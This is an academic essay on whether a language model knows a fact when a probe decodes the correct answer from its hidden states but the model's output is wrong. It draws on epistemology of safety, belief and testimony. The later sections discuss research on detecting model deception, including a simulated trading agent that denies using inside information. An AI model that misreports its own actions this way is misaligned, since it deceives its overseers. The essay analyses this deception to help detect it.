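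The results on engineering sketches give less support for treating a decoded answer as the model's own belief. When Liang and colleagues asked the models to name the relation between two elements, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.34, while probes on the same examples scored about 0.7. One model gave the same label 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such label preferences raised the models' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38. Pushing the hidden states from "no constraint" towards "parallel" produced the answer "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, no better than pushing in random directions.

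Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised their scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. As Liang and colleagues point out, fine-tuning changes the hidden states as well as the output, so it may have taught the models something new rather than only how to report relations they already knew.

Pushing worked much better in Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting text and asked for one name's task. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, then let the remaining layers run. In a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. Overall accuracy rose from 32% to 75%, and the method used only the probe's answers,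 never the correct ones.

So the later layers can act on the information that the probe decodes. This doesn't show that they normally do, because the push was half as long as the hidden state, and a model may respond to a large change along a direction it usually ignores. Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. For the Canberra model, one could remove the probe's direction under the seven good wordings. If the answer changed to Sydney, that would be evidence that the model relies on the direction. One could then push along the direction under the three bad wordings, and a change to Canberra would be evidence that the model could have relied on it there too.

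### Probes trained to ignore the wording

Rewording raises a problem of its own. The research group EleutherAI developed a method called VINC (variance, invariance, negative covariance) on the reasonable assumption that a consistent person gives about the same credence to every paraphrase of a statement. Among other things, it penalises a probe for changing its score between paraphrases. If $X_i$ contains the hidden states for all the paraphrases of statement $i$, and $w$ is the probe's weight vector, the penalty over $n$ statements is

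$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i)\,w$$

This is the average variance of the probe's scores within a set of paraphrases. It is zero when every paraphrase of a statement gets the same score.

A low penalty is weak evidence about the model, because a probe can achieve one whatever the hidden states are. Ten hidden states differ from one another in at most nine independent directions. If each state has 4,096 dimensions, many weight vectors are perpendicular to all nine, and any of them gives the ten wordings exactly the same score. A single probe can do this for 455 statements at once, with ten wordings each, even in a network with random weights, though it needn't be accurate.

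VINC makes the readout steadier in two other ways. It erases linear information about which paraphrase the model received, and it averages the scores of all the paraphrases before the probe's accuracy is measured. These steps are sensible if the aim is to extract the right answer, but they mean the published accuracy can't show whether the answer would have changed from one paraphrase to the next.

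VINC didn't help much when EleutherAI tested it on "quirky" models, which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues had trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC had an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a probe that used only the difference between the average true state and the average false state. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful" but said that VINC's penalty for outputs that change with the wording might be slightly useful.

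If the probe is still steady and right on new wordings of new facts, the hidden states have a component that tracks the answer and doesn't vary with the wording. But the model may also rely on other components. In the earlier example, the gap between Canberra and Sydney was $h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ stayed the same under all ten wordings and $h_2$ caused the flips. A probe trained for steadiness would become steady by reading $h_1$ and ignoring $h_2$, the part of the state that makes the model say "Sydney".

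### What control tasks can rule out

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a general check on how much of a result is due to the probe. A probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the hidden states it is trained on. To measure that ability, researchers train the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones could have memorised most of its answers.

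The random labels should preserve whatever shortcut the researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this. Its probes might have succeeded by detecting a state's position in the chain of reasoning, since earlier states worked better, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. The equivalent for the Canberra probe is to shuffle which city counts as correct within each question.

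Control tasks are better at detecting probes that memorise than probes that reason. A probe could learn to add and still fail completely on random labels, because they have no pattern to learn. The probes in the engineering study had high selectivity, between 0.56 and 0.60, even though probes on networks with random weights achieved much of the same performance. Selectivity therefore complements the comparisons with raw inputs and random weights but can't replace them.

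A probe is less likely to pass by accident when it is tested on held-out facts and in new situations. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions that the models answered truthfully, and found that the probes usually still worked on harder questions and in prompts containing "Bob", where the models gave wrong answers. A probe that had only learned to predict the output would have failed on those prompts. However, these models had learned both the right answers and when to give wrong ones, so the right answer may be easier to separate from the output than it would be in a model that has simply confused Sydney with Canberra.

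### When a stable readout supports belief

A probe that gives the same answer under every wording is evidence of belief only if the steadiness belongs to something the model itself relies on. For the Canberra probe, that means obtaining results like these:

| Test | Result that would support belief |
|---|---|
| Fix the probe using other countries and other phrasings, then test it on Australia | It still ranks Canberra first under all ten wordings |
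| Train the same kind of probe on the raw text and on a network with random weights | Both do much worse |
| Include tempting errors for many countries, such as Istanbul for Turkey | The probe ranks the capital above the better-known city |
| Find capitals that the model consistently gets wrong, in answering and in judging proposed answers | The probe decodes the model's wrong answer |
| Remove the probe's direction under the good wordings | The model becomes less likely to answer correctly, and its other abilities are unaffected |

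The fourth test conflicts with the usual practice of scoring a probe by how often it is right. Probes trained on correct answers may do badly on this test. A probe that always found the truth, including truths the model shows no other sign of having learned, would be a poor candidate for a readout of the model's beliefs.

None of the studies discussed here runs all five tests on one model and one set of facts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) came closest to testing detectors against known beliefs, by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verifying those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on hidden states had worked on models simply told to lie, but did much worse on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

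We can also test for belief without a probe, by asking a related question. People show their beliefs in what they do later as well as in their answers to direct questions. If the Canberra model answers "Sydney" under a bad wording, we can also ask it, in the same wording, which state or territory the capital is in. If it answers the Australian Capital Territory, the correct city is influencing at least some of its output. If it answers New South Wales, the model is treating Sydney as the capital, though the correct city may still be decodable.

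## Which of the two the safety condition should apply to

Even if the Canberra probe passed all five tests of belief, the model would still answer "Sydney" under three wordings in ten, and philosophers could disagree about whether those answers count against its knowledge. One side can argue from what the safety condition applies to, and the other from what people use the word "know" for.

### The argument for hidden states

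The argument for applying the safety condition to hidden states has four premises:

1. Safety is a condition on belief. Someone who knows a thing could not easily have believed falsely about it.
2. The answer that a probe decodes from the model's hidden states is what the model believes.
3. The decoded answer is correct under every wording in the set.
4. When a speaker with a correct belief gives a wrong answer, the speaker has failed to express the belief, and such failures don't take away knowledge.

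It follows that the Canberra model meets the safety condition, and that its three wrong answers are like slips of the tongue.

The first premise fits how Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard state the condition. The next two depend on experiments, which so far give them limited support. The fourth seems right for the teacher who says "Tuesday" when she means Thursday, but she makes that mistake once and would correct it if a pupil repeated it back to her. Under greedy decoding, the Canberra model makes its mistake every time it gets one of the three bad wordings. If the teacher said "Tuesday" whenever a pupil asked her in a certain way, her colleagues might doubt that she knew the date.

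### Knowing without being sure

The philosopher Colin Radford gave a well-known example of someone who seems to know more than he can confidently say. Ambardekar retells it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian, on English history. Jean sincerely says he knows nothing about it, and he needs prompts to answer. But he gets some answers right because he once learned them. Radford concluded, "He remembers, so he knows."

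*Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) discusses a version with a student called Kate. She has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, but when the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", which is correct, but feels that she is only guessing. Kate seems to know the answer but has no confidence in it, so some philosophers conclude that a person can know something without believing it.

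Rose and Schaffer reply that "belief" has two senses. An *occurrent* belief is a thought that someone consciously endorses at the time. A *dispositional* belief is information available to the mind for endorsement, such as a sleeping person's belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Kate has only the dispositional belief, but they argue that this is all knowledge requires. Her memory still holds the date and seems to guide what she writes. Panic *masks* her belief, as packaging can mask a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking when it is hit.

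Surveys conflict on whether most people would agree. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, in *Knowing Without Believing* (2011), presented Kate's case and four others like it. Most respondents said the person in the story knew the fact, but only a minority said the person believed it. When Rose and Schaffer repeated the surveys with questions that brought out the dispositional sense of "believe", the results reversed.

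Kate's case supports the argument for hidden states less than it seems to, because she writes the right year. Suppose she panics and writes "1601" instead. Her memory may still hold the date, but it no longer guides what she writes. If she calms down an hour later and says "1603", most people would probably still say she knew it all along. The seven good wordings could likewise show that the model had the information.

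But the comparison between a bad wording and a mask is uncertain. Panic is temporary and comes from outside Kate's memory, whereas the model's obstacle is permanent, since the same weights produce "Sydney" from the same three wordings every time. If a glass always survives blows from the left because of its shape, it isn't fragile on that side, so there is no fragility there to mask. The defender of hidden states can reply that Kate's difficulty also lies inside her, in what Rose and Schaffer call the pipeline from stored belief to consciousness. On that view, a wrong answer is excusable if later layers suppressed the correct one, but not if the wording prevented the model from recalling it.

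The two senses of belief create a further problem for the argument. Rose and Schaffer's dispositional beliefs last while a person sleeps. In a model, the weights last from one question to the next. The hidden states exist only during a run, and the model computes them afresh for each wording, so they are closer to occurrent beliefs. If knowledge requires only a dispositional belief, the model has the same belief under all ten wordings, and rewording the question can't show that it might have believed something else. The relevant close cases would be ones in which its training had gone slightly differently. If knowledge instead requires a correct occurrent belief on each occasion, the ten wordings are a sensible test, but Kate's case no longer supports the argument, because she has no occurrent belief.

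If Kate knows without believing, as some think, safety can't only be a condition on belief, because she has no belief for it to apply to. It would have to apply to something else, such as her memory or her answer.

### Information that isn't a belief

A state can carry information, and even help to produce beliefs, without being a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such states *subdoxastic*. One of his examples comes from an experiment by Bela Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, people saw that part as nearer or further away than the rest. Some state in their visual system must have registered the difference between the two images, but people couldn't report that difference and had no idea why some dots looked nearer or further away.

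Stich gives two reasons for not calling this state a belief. The first is access, since people can normally report what they believe and become aware of it when they think about it. The second is *inferential integration*, which means that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. In Stich's example, your brain stores a grammatical rule that you couldn't state, and you also believe that if the rule exists, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believed that the rule exists would conclude at once that Chomsky is mistaken, but you wouldn't, because your stored rule only helps you to understand and judge sentences.

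This makes the second premise harder to establish. If removing a probe's direction changes the answers, that can show that the model uses the information, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief. But people also use their subdoxastic states. Julesz's subjects form beliefs about depth using the difference between the two images, but their representation of that difference is not itself a belief.

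The philosopher Gilbert Harman counted many more states as beliefs. As Stich describes his view, perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and whatever someone uses as data for inference is something they believe. Stich accepts that there may be inference at that level, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. Harman's view would make it easy to find beliefs in a model, perhaps too easy. In the earlier example, $h_1$ favoured Canberra under every wording and $h_2$ pushed the model towards Sydney. If using a state is enough to make it a belief, both would be beliefs, and the probe would have found one of two that conflict.

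By Stich's standards, the Canberra model does fairly well on access. It can report the answer under seven wordings, so its state is unlike a stored rule of grammar, which ordinary speakers can never report. Stich also allows for beliefs that a person can't report because some mechanism prevents it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. A defender of hidden states could say that the bad wordings prevent the model from reporting the answer in the same way. This defence is weaker for the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first but the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. Those answers may be subdoxastic, unless another prompt can elicit them.

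To test integration, one could ask related questions under a bad wording, such as the earlier question about which state or territory the capital is in. One question isn't enough, since Stich argues that a belief can support inferences on almost any topic. If the model reasoned from Canberra on many unrelated topics and said "Sydney" only when naming the capital, its wrong answer would look like a failure of expression. If it reasoned from Sydney, the correct answer in its hidden states would be much like the stored grammatical rule.

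The two standards can also conflict. A later essay on the Philosophy of Brains website, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is consciously aware of a grammatical principle and ready to affirm it, but never draws the conclusion about Chomsky. A model could be in the same position, naming Canberra whenever a user asked for Australia's capital but otherwise reasoning as if the capital were Sydney.

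### When flips weaken the belief itself

Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe something is to match a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of tendencies people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when she wants one, to infer that the fridge isn't empty, and to feel surprised if she finds none. The more of these tendencies she has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she has the belief. Schwitzgebel rejects the idea that a belief is something stored in the mind, which a good enough instrument might read.

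On this view, the "Sydney" answers partly determine whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital, rather than just being poor evidence of an underlying belief. Naming the capital when asked is one of the most central tendencies in the stereotype. This counts against the fourth premise's assumption that the belief is intact and only its expression has gone wrong.

Schwitzgebel does excuse some failures. If a man hides his beer from a thirsty guest, or has blacked out, his silence doesn't count against his belief that he has beer. Misunderstanding a question is also an excuse. If the model takes "I'm visiting Australia's capital, so which city am I going to?" as a question about where tourists usually go, "Sydney" is a reasonable answer to that question. But if nothing like this explains a denial, the failure counts against the belief, especially if it suggests that the person would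 depart from the stereotype in other ways.

A person can be somewhere between believing a claim and not believing it. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she speaks Spanish, she correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. Whether we should say she believes the rule depends on whether we want to predict what she will say in a debate about grammar or how she will speak. Whether we should say the Canberra model believes the right answer might similarly depend on where people use it. We could say so if it is used in a quiz program that always asks "What is the capital of Australia?", but not if it is used in a travel service whose customers write long, chatty messages.

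He insists that Ellen would be confident in each situation, though inconsistently across them, rather than just uncertain. The Canberra model could be either uncertain or inconsistently confident. If Canberra and Sydney are the only options, the earlier score gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 give Canberra a probability of about 52% under the good wordings and 48% under the bad ones. A model with those probabilities is uncertain under both, but greedy decoding turns the small difference into opposite answers, which makes its view appear to change. If the probabilities were 95% and 5%, the model would be much more like Ellen.

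Schwitzgebel wrote his account for human beings, and it gives conscious experience an important role, which lets him recognise beliefs that never show in behaviour. He counts Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers" as believers because of what they think and feel, although they can't act on their beliefs about the weather. If a model never outputs or reasons from an answer that a probe can decode, only the model's experiences could make that answer a belief on his account, and nobody has settled whether models have experiences.

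### The argument for assertions

The argument for applying the safety condition to assertions begins with what attributions of knowledge are for. The philosopher Edward Craig proposed that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants, the people worth asking about something. He distinguished an informant, who tells others things, from a mere source of information, from which others can find things out. One can state the argument like this:

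1. To say that someone knows the answer to a question is to mark them as a good informant on it.
2. A good informant could not easily have given a wrong answer to someone who asked that question.
3. Users who want to know Australia's capital could easily have asked in any of the ten wordings, and the model's answers are all they have to go on.

It follows that the Canberra model doesn't know the capital, because under three of those wordings it would have told them "Sydney".

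Craig's distinction also explains how the probe can be useful even if the model doesn't know. When researchers decode "Canberra" from a hidden state, they treat the model as a source of information, and the hidden state is like the tracks in the snow that Hofweber and colleagues describe.

The first premise is the weak one. Craig offered an explanation of why people have the concept of knowledge, not a definition that settles every case. A person can apparently know something without being a good informant about it. Many people think Kate knows the date during her exam, but she is a poor informant because she would tell anyone who asked that she had no idea. A paralysed person may know a great deal and be unable to tell anyone. Two examples from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggest that a person can also be a good informant about something without knowing it.

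### Good answers from speakers who don't believe them

Lackey's first example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. She is a creationist who thinks the theory of evolution is false, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and teaches it to her class. Her pupils seem to learn something true from her that she doesn't believe herself.

In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben calls what Stella does a *selfless assertion*. The speaker makes a claim on the basis of good evidence but doesn't believe it. If knowledge requires belief, Stella's assertions can be safe even though she doesn't know that what she teaches is true.

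A supporter of the argument for assertions could reply that Stella does know. Four experiments by Turri (2015) give this reply some support, because participants judged that selfless speakers both believed and knew what they asserted. Tebben, however, argues against replies that treat such speakers as believing what they assert. Turri's results may also reflect how readily people infer belief from confident speech, an inference that needs care when the speaker is a language model.

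In Lackey's second example, the consistent liar, Bertha regularly mistakes one kind of animal for another after a brain injury, and she also lies about what she thinks she has seen. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it was a deer. The two faults cancel out, so her reports are reliable even though her beliefs are false. A model that followed Novak's pattern, answering Canberra while the probe decoded Sydney, would resemble her. Users could depend on such a model, but if hidden states are beliefs, its belief about Australia's capital would be false every time.

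Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, takes Lackey's examples to show that people can learn through testimony something that nobody knew before. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the theory of testimony assesses the hearer's belief, not the speaker's. So even if Stella's pupils know that humans evolved, it doesn't follow that she does. Likewise, a user may come to know from a model that Canberra is the capital, which leaves open whether the model knew it. This reply therefore undermines the inference from what users need to what the model knows.

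### What users need

Assertion safety may still matter, because users may need it to gain knowledge themselves. Goldberg (2005), however, argued in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony* that a hearer can gain knowledge even from a statement that could easily have been false. In his example, Frank pours away the leftover milk every morning but puts the empty carton back in the fridge until noon. One morning he forgets to pour it away. His sister Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right only because Frank forgot. Frank says nothing, but he is in the room and would have corrected Mary if she had been wrong. According to Goldberg, this makes Sonny's belief safe, although Mary's statement was not.

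Madison, in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, sides with an objection that Lackey poses as a dilemma. When Sonny first believes Mary, before Frank has had a chance to speak, his belief depends only on what she said and is as unsafe as her statement. If his belief later becomes safe, that is partly because of Frank, so the belief no longer rests on her testimony alone. Madison concludes that nobody can get a safe belief solely from unsafe testimony.

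A probe could play Frank's part if a company ran the Canberra probe alongside the model and withheld any answer that differed from the decoded one. Users would see "Canberra" under seven wordings and nothing under the other three. Their beliefs would be safe across the ten wordings, but partly because of the probe. Without such a check, steady hidden states don't help someone who has only the model's answer. If Madison is right, that person's belief can be safe only if the answer is safe.

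In another example, from Charlie Pelling, a farmer called Fred hears a rustle on his land, assumes that Randy made it, and shouts that Randy is trespassing. Something else could easily have made the noise, so Fred could easily have been wrong. But Randy could hear the shout only if he was on the land, so he could not easily have believed it falsely. Madison thinks this example fails, like Goldberg's, because the safety of Randy's belief depends on more than Fred's testimony. Similarly, if an app changed every request to "What is the capital of Australia?" before passing it to the model, its users could not easily get the wrong answer. Their beliefs would be safe because of the app, and the model would be no more reliable than before.

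In *Assertion and safety*, Pelling (2013) proposes that an assertion is proper only if it is safe, meaning that the speaker could not easily have asserted something false in a similar case. By this standard, the Canberra model's seven correct answers are improper as well as unsafe, because it would have answered "Sydney" to a similarly worded question. Stella meets the standard if she could not easily have told her class something false.

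Williamson's *knowledge norm* is stricter about Stella, since it forbids anyone to assert what they don't know. It might be more lenient about the Canberra model. If the argument for hidden states succeeds and the model knows the capital, its seven correct answers are proper and only the three wrong ones break the rule. *No norm of assertion* denies that assertion needs a special rule, because people already have a general duty not to act on badly founded beliefs. This duty doesn't obviously cover the model's wrong answers, because if the decoded answer is its belief, the fault in saying "Sydney" is that the model didn't act on a well-founded belief.

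On the arguments so far, the most defensible position is that where the safety condition should apply depends on whose knowledge is in question. To judge whether the model knows something, we should apply the condition to its beliefs, and to hidden states only where there is good evidence that they are beliefs. The condition should apply to the model's answers when the question is whether a user can gain knowledge from those answers alone. The thought experiments don't support substituting either test for the other.

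### Information for one question and not another

Both arguments assume that the model has a single answer to the question of what Australia's capital is, and they disagree about where to look for it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a way to drop that assumption. They argue that a description of what information someone has must also specify the conditions under which they can access it.

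Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows her, he immediately replies that she lives in 23-H, but when someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say that Jack believes that she lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Calderon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in language models, which had more trouble with reverse questions.

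Elga and Rayo describe people like Jack with an *access table*. Each row pairs an *elicitation condition*, which is a situation in which the person has to make a choice, with the information available to them in that situation. They use "information" for false information too. A table for the Canberra model could look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible to the model |
|---|---|
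| A user asks for the capital in a short, direct question | Canberra is the capital of Australia |
| A user asks for the capital in a long, chatty message | Sydney is the capital of Australia |
| A user asks whether Canberra is the capital | To be tested |
| A user asks which state or territory the capital is in | To be tested |

(The first two rows assume that the three bad wordings are the long, chatty ones.)

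The table has no row for the probe because a researcher who reads a hidden state isn't presenting the model with a choice, and the model does nothing with the result. The probe gives *the researcher* access to the information. If the company in the earlier example used the probe to filter answers, a table for the whole system should include a row for it.

The table shows some details that "the model knows" and "the model doesn't know" leave out. Elga and Rayo compare two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard, and the other does the opposite. Both witnesses are confused, but that description leaves out how they differ. Similarly, a model that fails on chatty messages differs from one that fails on direct questions, even if both answer seven out of ten wordings correctly. Users can see from the table which wordings to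 avoid.

How much an access table explains depends on how one divides its rows. A table with ten rows, one for each wording, would just list the model's answers, while a table with a single row couldn't represent the flips. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to account for what the person does but broad enough to give a systematic description. "Long, chatty messages" is a useful row because it lets us predict how the model will answer new messages. "The wordings that produce 'Sydney'" is not a useful row, because nobody can tell which wordings those are without asking the model first. If the bad wordings have nothing else in common, an access table adds little to a list of results.

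One could try to make safety relative to the rows as well. If $E$ is the group of wordings in one row, the model's answers are safe in that row when

$$A(q) \in \{c, \varnothing\} \ \text{ for every } q \in E$$

The Canberra model is safe for direct questions but not for chatty ones. A model's assertions are safe over the whole wording set only if they are safe in every row. But safety is easier to achieve in narrower rows, so the generality problem comes up again when we decide how broad to make a row.

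Access tables don't determine whether the model believes or knows that Canberra is the capital. Elga and Rayo, following Schwitzgebel, would say that someone believes a thing if their table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with believing it, though they don't say how much is enough. On this view, whether the Canberra model believes it could depend on the two untested rows. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that someone believes whatever appears in at least one row, but they note that David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge, on which a person knows something if any compartment of their mind knows it. Under Lewis's rule, the Canberra model could know the capital because of its answers to direct questions alone.

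Access tables also don't specify what happens inside. Two creatures with completely different brains could have the same table, and so could two models, one of which suppresses the right answer under chatty wordings while the other never recalls it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes between these kinds of explanation for people. Limited access may arise because someone's beliefs are split into separate fragments, or because of how they process what they have. A probe is one of the few tools that could tell such explanations apart in a model, even though the table has no row for it.

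In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo replace the statements in the rows with probabilities, so that a state of mind becomes a family of probability functions, one for each condition. This avoids exaggerating small differences. If a model gives Canberra 52% in one row and 48% in the next, the two rows are nearly identical, although its answers under greedy decoding would be opposites.

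### What researchers mean when they call it knowledge

Disagreement about the Canberra model may also reflect different definitions of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions from philosophy to language models. They asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with each definition on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who chose one of the two lowest ratings ("disagreed") or one of the two highest ("agreed").

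| A model knows *p* if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is true, and the model believes it along with everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| *p* is true, and the model believes it with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
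| *p* is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| The model believes *p*, and this leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

None of these is the safety condition, though the first comes close to testing it. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing something if it is much more confident in it than in the alternatives. Writing $B(p)$ for this, the first definition requires a stronger kind of belief, which they call belief⁺:

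$$B^+(p) \iff B(p) \;\wedge\; \forall q\,[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow B(q)] \;\wedge\; \neg\exists q\,[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)]$$

In an example from Fierro and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the first definition. But Fierro and colleagues think it meets the second, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, and the last, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true.

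The Canberra model also fails the first definition if its answers express its beliefs, since believing that Sydney is the capital contradicts believing that Canberra is. It may pass if only the decoded answers count. So even a strict definition of knowledge doesn't settle whether to look at hidden states or assertions, because the result depends on what counts as the model's belief. In practice, many studies credit a model with knowing a fact if it completes a single sentence correctly. Fierro and colleagues point out that one successful wording is then enough. This has much the same effect as Lewis's rule.

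The "knowledge bank" definition can also be interpreted in two ways. Under the first interpretation, a model knows whatever it outputs, so knowledge and assertion are the same thing. Under the second, some part of the model holds its knowledge separately, and researchers could in principle read that part. Fierro and colleagues knew of no study that had found such a part. Both groups of respondents rejected the definition, but they were not asked to choose between the two interpretations.

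The most popular definition overall requires the model to believe the truth for the right reasons. Under this definition, hidden states could matter even if they aren't beliefs, because they may show how the model reached its answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for internal differences between recalling a fact and guessing it. If the Canberra model recalls the capital under the good wordings, there is more reason to count those answers as knowledge than the same answers from a model that guesses.

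The survey also included a direct question about whether language models know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said that current models do and 54% that they don't, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% no. More people in both groups thought that models *could* have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The samples were small (about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists), all the respondents were volunteers, and the models they had in mind are now more than two years old. They rated the five definitions using a story about a scientist who discovers that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Nobody in the story has a correct belief but gives the wrong answer.

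## What the disagreement shows about honesty

A model that answers "Sydney" while a probe decodes "Canberra" can look like a liar, but being wrong, being dishonest and lying are different faults. A speaker is *truthful* if it says only what is true, and *honest* if it says only what it believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines both for AI systems, along with being *undeluded*, which means having only true beliefs. For every statement $S$:

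$$\text{Truthful:}\quad \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Honest:}\quad \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{Undeluded:}\quad \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

An honest system is therefore sure to be truthful only if it is also undeluded.

*Lying* requires more. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition: a liar makes a statement to someone else, believes that it is false, and intends the other person to believe it. The statement can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there. By the same reasoning, a model that followed Novak's pattern, answering "Canberra" while it believed "Sydney", would be dishonest every time, even though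 it was truthful about the capital.

### From a mismatch to dishonesty

The case against the Canberra model goes like this:

1. The model's hidden states represent Canberra as the capital.
2. So the model believes that Canberra is the capital.
3. The model asserts that the capital is Sydney.
4. A speaker who asserts what it believes to be false is dishonest.

If all four hold, the model is dishonest under three wordings. The step from representing an answer to believing it is already doubtful. Even if the model believes the decoded answer, the other half of the argument has problems.

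A model's output may not be the answer to which it gives the highest probability. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. Language models that choose words at random, weighted by probability, can look deceitful in the same way. A model that gives Canberra a 90% probability and Sydney 10% will output "Sydney" about once in ten tries. Random choice can't explain the Canberra model's answer, because that model uses greedy decoding and outputs "Sydney" only when Sydney has the higher score.

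The fourth premise is also too strong. The teacher who says "Tuesday" when she means Thursday has stated something she doesn't believe, so she doesn't meet the formula for honesty, but nobody would call her dishonest. A mismatch between belief and statement is dishonest in the ordinary sense only if it has the right kind of cause.

Shkolnikov proposes a way to look for that cause. Suppose a model in a simulated trading job has to report whether it used inside information. Denying a trade it made protects its gains, but confessing to a trade it never made gains it nothing. A model that favours the false report in both situations is just unreliable. If it favours the false report only when doing so protects its gains, the advantage of misleading someone is probably part of the cause. In his experiments on two families of open models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without this cause.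 In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a deceptive answer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes two ways to apply the word "lie" to systems whose beliefs and intentions are in dispute. One is to look for states in the model that work like beliefs and intentions. The other is to weaken the definition. *Truthful AI* does this by counting a false statement as a lie if the system selected it strategically for its own benefit, with little regard for truth, whatever the system believes. The "Sydney" answers aren't lies even in this weaker sense, because they benefit nobody.

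### Confabulation, "deception" and heterogeneity

The argument also assumes that in every divergence, a confident belief conflicts with a confident assertion. Liu and colleagues checked how often that happens. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with two possible answers (SciQ), and true and false claims written by volunteers and paid workers online (CREAK). For each item, they recorded the model's answer, the probe's answer, and the confidence of each.

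They described three ways a probe can outperform a model's answers. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the model do well on different questions, so one is often confident and right where the other is unsure. They put "deception" in quotation marks because they took the word from earlier papers, and they say they aren't claiming that the models intend anything.

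Most mismatches occurred when the probe or the answer was uncertain. "Deception" was common only on CREAK. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J, the larger of the two models.

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| The probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| A weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The model's answers on CREAK were about as accurate as random guessing. A model with a strong bias towards answering "true", whatever the claim, will be confidently wrong about most false claims, and comparing its answers with an accurate probe will classify many of those errors as "deception". Villuri and colleagues later found this kind of bias in a model that answered "yes" to every logic problem. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and thought that better prompts, especially for CREAK, would probably have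 changed the results.

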